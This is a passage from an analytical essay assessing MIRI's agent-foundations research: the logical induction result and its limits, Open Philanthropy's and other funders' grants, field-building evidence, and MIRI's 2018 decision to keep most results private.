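P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≥ *p*, with an error that shrinks over time.

If a reasoner learned that it would later think φ more than 95 percent likely, it should already think φ at least about 95 percent likely. This bears on Vingean reflection, where Gödel's theorem prevents an agent from proving that its own reasoning is sound. A logical inductor's trust in its reasoning comes from experience instead of proof. Similarly, for any length one can compute, it becomes confident that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than that length, but it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent. The self-trust theorem covers only the same algorithm on a later day, so it does not establish when an agent should trust a successor with a different design.

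### Distant digits of π

The paper's main example of reasoning without knowledge uses digits of π that are too far out for anyone to compute. The *n*th statement is that a particular digit is a 7, and the digit's position grows with *n* according to the Ackermann function, which increases so fast that even its early values are too large to write out.

If no efficient method can predict these digits, the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches 10 cents. If the prices stayed at 5 cents, a trader could buy 100 shares for $5, and about ten of them would eventually be worth $1 each, for a gain of about $5. If the prices stayed at 15 cents, the trader could sell 100 shares for $15 and later pay out about $10. At 10 cents, neither strategy makes money on average.

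A trader who bought all 100 shares at once, and kept buying while the digits remained unknown, might run up unlimited losses in some plausible world. The trader in the proof avoids this by never holding more than one share's worth of unsettled bets. It may have to wait a very long time between trades, but it can trade infinitely often, which is enough to exploit prices that stay wrong.

The price of each statement moves to zero or $1 once the process has calculated the digit. Until then, 10 percent is the sensible answer only if efficient traders can't predict the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues assume this without proving it. If there were a quick way to predict the digits, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to reflect those predictions.

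### Limits of the result

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". Their program sets each day's prices by a brute-force search through possible lists of prices. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction. No computer can carry out that method, but it resembles methods that machine-learning researchers use, such as combining the advice of many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones.

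Most of the guarantees are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens eventually. The prices will reflect a pattern after some day N, but N may be enormous, and there can be no general way to calculate it. Suppose a program could calculate when the price of any provable statement would pass 99 cents, or any other level below $1. Someone could then find out whether any given statement has a proof by searching for one while also checking for a price that is too low for a provable statement at that date. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a statement without a proof settles below $1. But no program can decide in general which statements of arithmetic have proofs, so the waiting times are uncomputable.

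*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies logical induction's lack of useful estimates of computing time as a gap for future research. It also points out that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do. Such a limit is important for safety because people trying to control an AI system would want to know what it cannot work out.

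A logical inductor does not make decisions. It does not even select which statements are worth considering, which any practical reasoner with limited time would have to do.

Despite these limits, the result gave outsiders something closer to a scorecard than MIRI's other work had. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, some since at least 1950. They designed their method to have two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. The method fails on efficiency and on choosing what to reason about. It also lacks one property that no computable method can combine with some of the others. Whether it has the remaining two is unclear.

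One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* saw no reason to think its chosen properties were the right ones. Logical induction answers that complaint much better, because one simple criterion produces so many properties that other people had asked for. A researcher could admire this without sharing MIRI's views about AI. But the authors chose which proposals to list, and they acknowledge that people may disagree about how well the method satisfies some of them, especially those it satisfies only in the limit.

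### What one favourable review shows

Open Philanthropy increased its support from $500,000 in 2016 to $3.75 million over three years in 2017, largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. It said the reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by the machine-learning community and at least one of its close advisers. Its explanation of the grant does not name the reviewer or quote the review, so readers cannot assess the reviewer's reasons as they could with the 2016 reviews.

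A single enthusiastic review is weak evidence if many people had a chance to write one. Suppose a funder asks 12 reviewers, and each has a 10 percent chance of being enthusiastic regardless of the research's merit. The chance that at least one is enthusiastic is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent.

A reviewer's praise is stronger evidence if few people's praise would have counted. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of being enthusiastic about weak work and a 40 percent chance if the work is strong. The funder starts with a 50 percent probability that the work is strong, and learns only that at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

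| People whose praise would have counted | Chance of at least one enthusiast if the work is weak | Chance if the work is strong | Probability that the work is strong, given at least one enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 27% | 78% | 74% |
| 12 | 72% | 99.8% | 58% |

Open Philanthropy's criteria favour the upper rows, because few people would have met all three. An outstanding researcher may also be better at telling strong work from weak. Still, the criteria do not settle how many people's reviews could have counted. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked about logical induction, or whether it had set the criteria before it received the review. If it described the criteria with this reviewer in mind, that number may have been larger than the criteria imply. Requiring an interest in AI safety could also have favoured people who were already sympathetic.

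A funder who knows about the unenthusiastic reviewers must count them too. If three people reviewed the work and exactly one was enthusiastic, the probability in the example would rise only from 50 to 64 percent. If exactly one of 12 was enthusiastic, it would fall to about 4 percent, because strong work should have impressed more of them.

The mostly lukewarm outside reviews of 2016 concerned other papers, so they are little evidence of whether logical induction was good. They are more relevant to MIRI's research as a whole, and a general support grant paid for all of it. One excellent result among several unimpressive ones might still justify the grant under hits-based giving, but a funder would then need to ask how often MIRI could produce another.

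Open Philanthropy said it would not generally offer a lab a comparable grant because of such a review alone. It said the review strengthened an existing case based on MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive perspective, history of work on the subject and agreement with Open Philanthropy's values. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research after considering its technical advisers' opinions and arguments as a whole.

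Open Philanthropy increased its grant partly for reasons unrelated to logical induction. It had made several more grants in AI safety since 2016, so it was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like an exceptional endorsement. It now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's annual budget, up from roughly a quarter in 2016.

The new grant, at $1.25 million a year, was within the range that Open Philanthropy had thought defensible in 2016, which went up to $1.5 million. The review is therefore better described as helping to move Open Philanthropy towards the top of its existing range than as persuading a sceptic of MIRI's programme.

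### What the result was supposed to be for

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues expected logical induction to have several uses. Economists and game theorists could use logical inductors in their models instead of reasoners who know every logical fact. Computer scientists might develop practical methods from it, as they had from ideas like Solomonoff's. AI designers might find it easier to make a system reliable if they could relate its shortcuts to an ideal method they understood.

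Soares gave a more modest account in 2018, when he presented MIRI's research as deconfusion. He called the logical induction paper "an artifact witnessing that deconfusion", and said he had been excited to have such a theory at all, not by any particular algorithm or theorem in it. The theory gave "at least a clue" about why mathematicians use words like "probably", which he thought was relevant to AI because AI systems might also reason about mathematics that way.

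This account fits the paper's limits, since it does not require anyone to run the algorithm. But Soares was writing two years after publication, and he claimed less for the result than the paper's own list of uses does. If a funder gave money in the hope of more reliable AI systems, a better understanding of how mathematicians use "probably" would not by itself have achieved that goal.

MIRI itself thought the result might have practical consequences, some of them bad. Anna Salamon recalled in Soares's update that MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. That caution is hard to reconcile with the idea that the result only clears up confusion, though MIRI may have been unsure what others would do with it.

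### Who has used it since

Later work by other theorists offers a check on the result that does not depend on MIRI's account or on one reviewer. But a citation may only acknowledge that two papers share a subject. To count as direct use of logical induction, a researcher's work should need its definition, algorithm or one of its theorems.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) directly uses logical induction, which it calls the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. It rewrites the algorithm as a prediction market that tracks what each trader owns. If such a market paid out only when a theorem prover proved a statement, its prices would be the probabilities that statements have proofs, and a statement and its negation could both be priced near zero. The paper avoids this by valuing shares in all plausible worlds, a feature it takes from logical induction.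 Exactly one of the two statements is true in each world, so their probabilities add up to 1. The paper applies this feature to a problem about betting, which is only distantly related to the design of safe AI.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) comes closer to one of the uses MIRI had hoped for. Demski was at MIRI, and the other two were at Carnegie Mellon University. The three wanted a theory of decisions for agents that cannot work out every logical consequence of what they know. The usual assumption that agents can do so leads to contradictions when an agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent, as in a game where other players predict its moves.

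In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, a hypothesis consists of recommended decisions and predicted rewards. A rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those whose recommendations earn the high rewards predicted. The researchers then prove a folk theorem for such agents. Folk theorems are results in game theory that describe the wide range of behaviour players can settle into.

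The hypotheses resemble the traders in logical induction. Both theories set standards for how a reasoner responds to every efficient rival, and those standards apply only in the long run. The new theory also covers decisions, which logical induction does not. It is best described as an extension of the same approach, because a shared structure does not show that its proofs depend on the earlier theorems. The new theory is evidence that the approach was fruitful, but weaker evidence of outside interest, since one of its authors worked for MIRI.

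The connection with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems, is looser still. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) aim to make precise the arguments mathematicians use to estimate an answer without proving it. The main principle is to treat two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to. For example, if two parts of a circuit are each on for half of all inputs, a first estimate is that both are on for a quarter of them. An argument that they usually switch on together would raise the estimate.

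Christiano and colleagues are looking for a general procedure that accepts good arguments of this sort and rejects spurious ones, and they discuss possible applications to machine learning. Like Garrabrant and his colleagues, they want reasonable beliefs about mathematical facts before a proof is available, but they credit their principle to the mathematician Terence Tao, not to MIRI. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which develops similar estimates from arguments given as inputs, describes Christiano and his colleagues' work as the most closely related to its own and Tao's as perhaps the closest earlier attempt.

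Christiano had reviewed logical induction for Open Philanthropy in 2016, so he already knew the result when he and his colleagues chose this different starting point. To count their research as a benefit of logical induction, someone would have to identify a definition or theorem that they took from it.

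## Talent and field-building as a second justification

Even if nobody uses logical induction to design an AI system, the grants that paid for it may have helped to produce AI safety researchers. A mathematician who spends two years at MIRI learns about AI risk, meets other people who study it, and may later do useful research of a different kind. Funders use the term field-building for work that increases the number and skill of people working on a problem. This argument for funding theory does not depend on whether HRAD would apply to real systems, which Dewey doubted. But it does require evidence that paying for theory brings in people who would not otherwise have joined the field.

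### What Open Philanthropy hoped to gain

When it explained its 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that supporting MIRI would increase the total supply of technical researchers who thought carefully about safe AI. It did not expect MIRI to take many of them from places where they would do more good, such as the top AI labs. This matters because a grant that moves someone from one safety job to another adds nobody to the field.

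Open Philanthropy also wanted a wider variety of views among researchers. MIRI's staff put an unusually high probability on catastrophic accidents and were pessimistic about making AI systems safe in a robust and general way. Open Philanthropy thought it would probably help to have some people in the field who were mainly interested in how the standard approaches could go wrong.

MIRI had also inspired or helped a number of researchers and effective altruists who seemed to be doing useful work. It had given substantial early support to two organisations that Open Philanthropy later funded, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented school students. Open Philanthropy took this record as a reason to expect further, unpredictable benefits. The inference is reasonable, but neither organisation came out of MIRI's mathematical research. Both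 are evidence about the people at MIRI, so they would support funding MIRI for almost any kind of work.

However, Open Philanthropy believed that some mainstream researchers had avoided AI safety for fear of being associated with MIRI. If so, MIRI had kept some people out of the field as well as bringing others in, and nobody had counted either group.

### Why Dewey and Soares did not rely on it

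In 2017, Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's then-current funding for technical AI safety research to come from field-building. He wanted more people who deeply understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. But he thought HRAD was significantly worse at producing them than other safety research, because few AI researchers had taken an interest in it. This made him much keener to fund the other research, even before he compared how likely each was to solve anything.

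Soares rejected the argument in MIRI's 2018 update, writing that MIRI was "simply and only aiming to directly make research progress" and was not trying to build the field or win influence. He thought well-aimed outreach could be very valuable, but said it already made up a large majority of the research activity motivated by AI safety. He counted as outreach the work of people who chose technical problems partly to draw others in, which is close to what Dewey wanted to fund. Soares also believed that conceptual breakthroughs tended to come from small communities. He admitted that MIRI's new policy of keeping most results private would make it harder to attract and assess new researchers.

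Soares's statement does not refute the talent argument, because an organisation can train people without making that its goal. But it means that a donor who gave to MIRI mainly for field-building was paying for a by-product.

### MIRI's workshops, fellowships and grants

In practice MIRI did a good deal of training. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes a large investment in growing its own team and "generally into activities aimed at increasing the amount of alignment research in the world". That is hard to square with Soares's account, although much of it was recruitment for MIRI itself. The main programmes that year were these:

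| Programme | Size in 2018 | Reported cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk for Computer Scientists, workshops with all expenses paid | Eight workshops | No separate figure | One participant joined MIRI full-time and four became interns; about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year, and several went to other safety organisations |
| AI Summer Fellows Program, run with CFAR | 2.5 weeks, 30 places, over 170 applications | No separate figure | A burst of short research write-ups and some continuing collaborations |
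| Research internships | Nine interns, about 2.5 months each | About $170,000 | MIRI wanted to hire three and had made offers to two |
| AI Safety Retraining Program | Two grants | $54,000 | One recipient became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit |

The workshops introduced computer scientists and programmers to AI risk, taught some of CFAR's reasoning techniques and described the work of MIRI and other safety groups. The summer fellowship was closer to agent foundations, and was more mathematical in 2018 than in 2017, when 50 people applied for 20 places. Scott Garrabrant also wrote exercises on fixed points, the mathematics behind the prices in logical induction, to teach newcomers the field's main tools.

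The results look encouraging, but MIRI did not report how many people attended the workshops, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. Much of the recruiting was also for MIRI's new software research, which needed engineers. An engineer hired through a workshop is evidence that MIRI could attract talent, but only weak evidence that agent foundations research could.

Open Philanthropy deliberately funded some of this field-building. It gave $150,000 specifically for the retraining programme, which let people take a few months off to study machine learning. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* explains a grant of $2,652,500 over two years. Three of the four planned activities it lists are the summer fellowship, the workshops and the internships, and the fourth is alignment research.

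### What people in the field said had influenced them

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the most detailed attempt to measure such influence. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on, or were interested in, problems that could affect the very long-term future. Many worked on AI risk, and others worked on biosecurity or on building the effective altruism community.

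Open Philanthropy and its advisers picked people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. They invited 242 and got 217 replies. A $200 payment, for what Rose guessed was three hours' work, helped the response rate. Advisers also gave each respondent a weight for the expected value of their career, so an influence on someone with a weight of 100 counted ten times as much as the same influence on someone with a weight of 10.

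Open Philanthropy first asked what had most increased the good each person expected to do, without suggesting any answers. It then asked about 34 organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places. Each influence earned 10 points if it had "helped a lot", 3 if it had helped and 1 if it had helped slightly, and lost points on the same scale if it had hindered. The top influences scored about 40 times as many points as the bottom ones, and none got more than 10 percent of the total.

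Seven influences did well on all of Rose's measures: the career adviser 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Peter Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky. OpenAI, CFAR and the forum LessWrong did as well on some measures but worse on others. MIRI was one of the 34 influences but is in neither group. Rose published only the top ten on each measure, so MIRI may have ranked just below them or near the bottom.

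MIRI's supporters could fairly claim some of the credit given to others. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and it published a book of his essays. CFAR's score comes partly from the computer science workshops and the summer fellowship, which it ran with MIRI. When respondents named one of these programmes among their most important influences, Rose split the credit equally between MIRI and CFAR, as Anna Salamon had recommended. But Yudkowsky's most widely read essays are about reasoning and AI risk, and CFAR taught reasoning. The survey is therefore good evidence that people around MIRI brought others into the field, and very weak evidence that research on decision theory or logical uncertainty did.

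Several features of the survey limit even the first conclusion:

- It recorded mostly success stories. Anyone whom MIRI had put off AI safety altogether would not have received an invitation, so the survey could not test Open Philanthropy's fear about mainstream researchers. Organisations and writing from the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, did draw negative responses more often than others.
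- Most of the influences it captured probably date from 2015 to 2018. People often took two to four years to go from first hearing about these ideas to being known to the advisers, so the survey would have missed many people from MIRI's 2018 workshops.
- The answers depended on the question. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named a different organisation, work or meeting place once they saw the list from the one they had named unprompted.
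- Rose did not adjust the scores for cost, so they cannot show where another dollar would do most good.

Coefficient Giving ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, written by a member of its staff, cites both surveys and argues for spending more on bringing people into the field. The surveys support such spending in general, but a funder would need a further reason to bring people in through theoretical research.

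### What it costs to add one researcher

A training programme can easily claim too much, because some of its graduates would have become researchers without it. The relevant figure is

cost per additional researcher = cost of a place ÷ (chance of becoming a researcher with the programme − chance without it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a place on a summer programme costs $10,000 and that 20 percent of participants go on to do AI safety research. The programme could claim to produce a researcher for $50,000. But if 15 percent would have done so anyway, the programme adds only 5 percentage points, and each additional researcher costs $200,000.

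Earlier influences complicate the estimate further. In the comments on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, one reader pointed out that most students at MATS, a large AI safety training programme, arrive after dozens to hundreds of hours of reading, or after long involvement with other groups that somebody had to pay for. Suppose this earlier stage costs $5,000 a person and raises the chance of a research career from 5 to 15 percent:

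| What the funder pays for | Cost per person | Chance of becoming a researcher | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, local groups and introductory events | $5,000 | Rises from 5% to 15% | $50,000 |
| Summer programme for people who have had these | $10,000 | Rises from 15% to 20% | $200,000 |
| Both stages | $15,000 | Rises from 5% to 20% | $100,000 |

In this example, the summer programme looks impressive because it selects people who were already likely to succeed, while the cheaper stage contributes most of the benefit. Crediting each stage with every researcher who passed through it would count the same people twice.

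The calculation can also favour agent foundations. Suppose a programme in mathematical theory attracts people who would almost certainly have stayed in pure mathematics. If it raises their chance of doing AI safety research by 8 percentage points, from 1 to 9 percent, each additional researcher costs $125,000. Fewer participants become researchers, but more of those who do would not have done so otherwise. Reporting only how many graduates found jobs in the field would miss this.

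Nobody can observe what a participant would have done without the programme, but a programme with more good applicants than places could estimate it by choosing among them at random and following both groups. MIRI's summer fellowship had more than five applicants for every place in 2018, but one year's intake would have been too small. With 30 people in each group and the 20 and 15 percent figures above, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 10 percentage points, twice the size of the effect. Reducing this to 2.5 points would take about 460 people in each group. Small programmes would have to pool their results over many years, and few funders would wait that long.

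### Would other training do as well?

Employing theorists is an expensive way to train people. The larger grant that Open Philanthropy considered in 2016, for $1.5 million, would have cost $250,000 to $375,000 a year for each new researcher. The same money would have paid for about 55 retraining grants at their 2018 average of $27,000. A few months of study can't replace a year of research with experienced colleagues, and the $27,000 excludes the cost of guidance. Still, MIRI's retraining programme taught machine learning, so MIRI evidently did not think people had to learn agent foundations first.

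Funders also have more choice than in 2016. Coefficient Giving now has a team for field-building, and has funded MATS, introductory courses and university groups. University groups accounted for 65 to 75 percent of the benefit reported for groups in the 2020 survey. A funder who wants more AI safety researchers of any kind can fund such programs directly, and has little reason to fund theory for that purpose.

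People who want to study agent foundations in particular have fewer places to go. MATS covers AI safety broadly, Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS) brings in researchers from other sciences, and Iliad and Dovetail focus on mathematical work. Iliad's conference at Carnegie Mellon shows how small these efforts are. Having so few places makes each one more valuable to a funder who already believes in the theory, but it gives other funders no reason to believe in it.

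The case for training people also depends on timing. One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* expected funding for AI safety to grow so much soon, partly from donors connected with the AI company Anthropic, that good people and projects would be in short supply. If so, it makes sense to start training people now. Another reader asked whether advanced AI might arrive too soon for capacity building to be better than direct work. This worry is greater for agent foundations than for most other safety research because the work is slow, as Altair's experience suggests.

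### Whether the topic has to be worth studying

A funder could use the talent argument for almost any difficult subject if all that matters is how many clever people a grant attracts. String theory attracts gifted mathematicians, for example, and a funder could pay them to study it and introduce them to AI risk. To prefer agent foundations, a funder needs some benefit that comes from the subject itself. Open Philanthropy named one, the habit of asking how standard approaches could fail. Another possible benefit is that agent foundations attracts people whom machine learning does not. The large number of applications in 2018 is consistent with this, but nobody knows what the applicants would otherwise have done.

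Dewey saw the danger of funding a topic only because it was attractive. He thought a research direction had to be among the most promising available to be useful for field-building. One practical reason to agree is that able people will probably leave once they learn that their funder does not believe in the work. Another is that those who stay may learn to value results that are useful to no one.

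One MIRI internship went well as training because the problem was a good one. Evan Hubinger was a research intern at MIRI when he worked with Garrabrant and three outside collaborators on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The paper is about how training could produce a system with goals of its own, which is a form of the subsystem alignment problem. MIRI counted it as the main sign of its progress on that problem in 2018. The paper applies a question from agent foundations to machine learning, so what Hubinger and his coauthors learned could be useful whether or not anyone completes a theory of ideal agents.

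Whether the talent argument is a separate justification depends on what trainees do afterwards. If they stay in agent foundations and train others in it, their value depends on whether the theory will help, which is the question the argument was supposed to avoid. If they move to other safety research, their value depends on how much of their training they can still use. Christiano moved from MIRI's approach to machine learning, but one case cannot show how often this happens or whether he would have done as well without the theory. Employers could help answer the second question. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills that AI safety organisations needed. A funder who relies on the talent argument could similarly ask where former fellows in agent foundations now work and whether their employers think the mathematics helped.

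## Funding on trust when results are not published

Until late 2018, donors who doubted MIRI's research could read most of it. That November, in the update that explained deconfusion, Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most new results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI kept publishing some agent foundations research, but donors to its general budget were now also paying for work they could not see.

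### Why MIRI stopped publishing most results

Soares wanted MIRI to make progress quickly, and thought researchers would move faster if they spent less time explaining and defending their intuitions. He also doubted that outsiders would get much from half-formed ideas.

He also thought that working in public made researchers hold back. They avoided ideas whose consequences they had not had time to consider, because an idea about alignment might lead to more powerful AI five or ten years later. MIRI tried closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside them without a long approval process. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they could think more freely there. Postponing a worry until someone wanted to publish helped, even if the worry later turned out to be silly.

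Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain the danger of publishing. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the rounding error could be. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and Soares thought MIRI should share insights of this kind widely. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though someone can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. Publishing insights of that kind might help people build dangerous systems sooner. Soares thought it was very difficult to tell in advance which kind an insight would be. He also thought the danger would be smaller if advanced AI was already close, because a new theory would have little time to influence it.

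He also listed the policy's drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and get useful criticism, and prospective donors would find it harder to judge whether the work was worth supporting. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, and said they were the reason MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. One change since then was that MIRI was less short of money. It could therefore adopt the policy partly because it already had donors who trusted it.

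### What was left for a donor to judge

The policy was especially awkward for anyone who judged organisations by their output. Larks, a pseudonymous writer who compares AI safety organisations for donors each year, had done this in an earlier review by subjectively weighing each group's output against the resources it used. Larks called MIRI a long-shot bet on one view of how AI would develop, but "basically irreplaceable" if that view was right. In 2018 there was very little new MIRI research to assess.

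A donor who pays for secret research has little protection against a group that has found nothing, or that wrongly believes it has found something. But if donors refuse to fund secret research, researchers have a reason to publish dangerous ideas to get money. Neither policy is satisfactory, so donors looked for evidence other than published results.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report, Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, explained a $50,000 grant to MIRI, starting with its track record. Logical induction had surprised him, and although he was unsure how useful it was, he took it as some evidence that MIRI's methods could make progress. He also judged the staff exceptionally competent, and mentioned that MIRI had hired early employees of several good startups and Edward Kmett, a core developer of the programming language Haskell.

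Habryka also trusted the integrity of MIRI's core staff, and he considered their work on alignment when it brought them little money or status a strong sign of it. He therefore expected many of MIRI's choices to be good even when he could not see why. He pointed out that funders he trusted had supported MIRI, including Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports research on catastrophic risks.

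MIRI's integrity is a good reason to believe that it was not hiding failure in order to raise money, but a much weaker reason to believe that the hidden research would succeed, because honest and able people often pursue ideas that fail. MIRI's past success with logical induction is also only indirect evidence about the unpublished work, since logical induction was published mathematics and much of the unpublished work involved writing software.

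Habryka was enthusiastic but did not recommend a large grant, because MIRI's finances were solid and he thought an extra dollar would do more good at some other groups. He was unsure about this, because if a few organisations are far better than the rest, a funder should probably keep giving to the best ones even after they have met their immediate needs. But that works only if the funder can identify them, and he had trouble saying how confident he was.

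The fund gave MIRI another $100,000 the following year. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, Helen Toner wrote that MIRI was hard to evaluate, partly because its public work did not fit neatly into an existing discipline and partly because so much of its research was private. She relied on the team's record, some recent hires and the acceptance of a MIRI paper on decision theory by *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal. The acceptance was an outside check, since the journal had no obvious reason to favour MIRI, but the referees had judged one philosophy paper, not the unpublished research or its relevance to AI.

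In 2019 the fund had also made three grants of $30,000 each for independent deconfusion research. Alex Zhu, who recommended the grants, wrote that the recipients' research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them. He disclosed that he had co-founded a company with one recipient, who had been its chief technology officer. MIRI's researchers were to assess the quality of all three projects, and one of these researchers had already recommended one of the recipients. A donor who doubted MIRI's judgement would have learned little from these assessments, though MIRI's researchers may well have been the best-qualified judges available.

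### How Open Philanthropy set the size of its grants

Open Philanthropy explained its first two grants to MIRI at some length, but left the next two to a committee. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who set the size of grants to several large organisations connected with effective altruism. Members read material from the organisations, met to discuss them, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

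Averaging members' proposed grants gives unusual opinions more weight than a majority vote does. Suppose two members of a hypothetical group of five would give an organisation $5 million and the other three nothing. A majority vote would reject the grant, but the average is $2 million. Averaging suited hits-based giving because a project could get money without convincing most of the group.

In February 2019 the committee's votes led to a two-year grant, which MIRI announced as $2,112,500. Open Philanthropy added money that November, which brought the total to $2,652,500. A larger grant followed in 2020:

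| Grant | Amount | Average per year | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | $500,000 | A long account, with published reviews of three papers |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | $1,250,000 | A shorter account that relied heavily on one favourable review |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | $1,326,250 | Pros and cons much as before; the committee set the amount |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | $3,851,875 | The same |

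The four grants total about $14.6 million, roughly 70 percent of which came after MIRI had stopped publishing most results. Open Philanthropy explained the 2020 grant in a few sentences, saying that it still saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier accounts. In 2017 it had described itself as sceptical of MIRI's research. This doesn't explain why the committee wanted to give about three times as much per year as in 2017. MIRI's growth may be part of the reason. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 grant would cover roughly 60 percent of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021, whereas in 2017 Open Philanthropy had aimed for about half.

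MIRI's announcement also named a second donor, Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to give money through Open Philanthropy. He was to provide about $1.46 million. The partnership ended after prosecutors charged Delo. Open Philanthropy said in an update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky, 2019) that it had never received any money from him and that Moskovitz and Tuna had paid for all the affected grants. Good Ventures lists the grant as $6,243,750, which is the total without Delo's planned share. That share was therefore never paid, and it would not have been an independent second opinion on MIRI anyway, because Delo had left the choice of grants to Open Philanthropy.

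Open Philanthropy acknowledged the committee's weaknesses. It said it did not understand these organisations well enough to provide the oversight it wanted, given how much of their funding it supplied. It also thought individual donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations. It hoped that a committee would make its judgements less idiosyncratic. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy replaced the committee with two teams of grantmakers.

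The individual donors who gave to MIRI's 2018 fundraiser had even less evidence to judge by. MIRI set the lower of its two targets to cover its expected 2019 spending, and the higher one to cover the top of its estimate, $5.5 million. According to MIRI (2018), the campaign raised $946,981, which met the first target but fell about $253,000 short of the second. The average gift was about $2,700. Some donors gave despite the secrecy, but these figures don't show whether MIRI would have raised more without it.

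### Several recommenders with separate estimates

Jaan Tallinn gives money through a more elaborate procedure, the "S-Process" (short for "Simulation Process"), which the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). For every application, each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do, and can revise the estimates after discussing them with the others. Tallinn makes similar estimates of the value of deferring to each recommender. Software uses these estimates to simulate different ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

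In a hypothetical example, a recommender with $1 million to allocate thinks that the first $200,000 for a theorist would do 10 units of good per dollar, that any more would do 2, and that every other application would do 5. The theorist gets $200,000, even if no one else wants to fund them, and the other applicants share the rest. One participant in a past round described the money as going to whatever somebody most wants to fund, not to the winner of a vote.

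In 2025 there were 12 recommenders in three groups, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The fund also calculated an average of all their estimates and allocated some money by it. The recommendations most closely connected with agent foundations were these:

| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Average of all recommenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research programme | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
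| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, two projects | $43,000 | $161,000 | $40,000 | $244,000 |
| David Lorell, who works with Wentworth | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's group | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |

Together they come to about $1.7 million, or 5 percent of the $34.33 million the fund recommended, though the exact share depends on what counts as agent foundations. Two groups of recommenders supported all six, which is stronger evidence than support from one person. But the Fairness Track recommended nothing for any of them, which shows how much the choice of recommenders matters. Its members may have had other priorities rather than doubts about the mathematics.

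A further $1,607,000 was recommended for MIRI, although it was no longer mainly an agent foundations organisation. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were from MIRI. Only $46,000 came from their track and $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track, so they do not seem to have used their position to fund their employer. The participant in the earlier round reported that recommenders with a conflict of interest could answer questions about an applicant but could not join the discussion or fund the applicant. MIRI also had to persuade other donors, because $1,392,000 of the total depended on matching donations.

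For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund again planned to have six Main Track recommenders, with $10 million to $20 million to allocate, and expected to announce the results in September.

### Why agreement can count for less than it seems

Habryka counted other funders' support as a point in MIRI's favour. This is reasonable if those funders judged MIRI independently. But Open Philanthropy, the largest of them, thought people overestimated how closely it had looked into MIRI, and Andrew Critch, who founded BERI, had worked at MIRI and helped write *Logical Induction*. If the funders relied on one another's judgement, the support of five may rest on evidence from only one or two.

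A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose *n* people make equally accurate estimates, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. This is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. Their average is then as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

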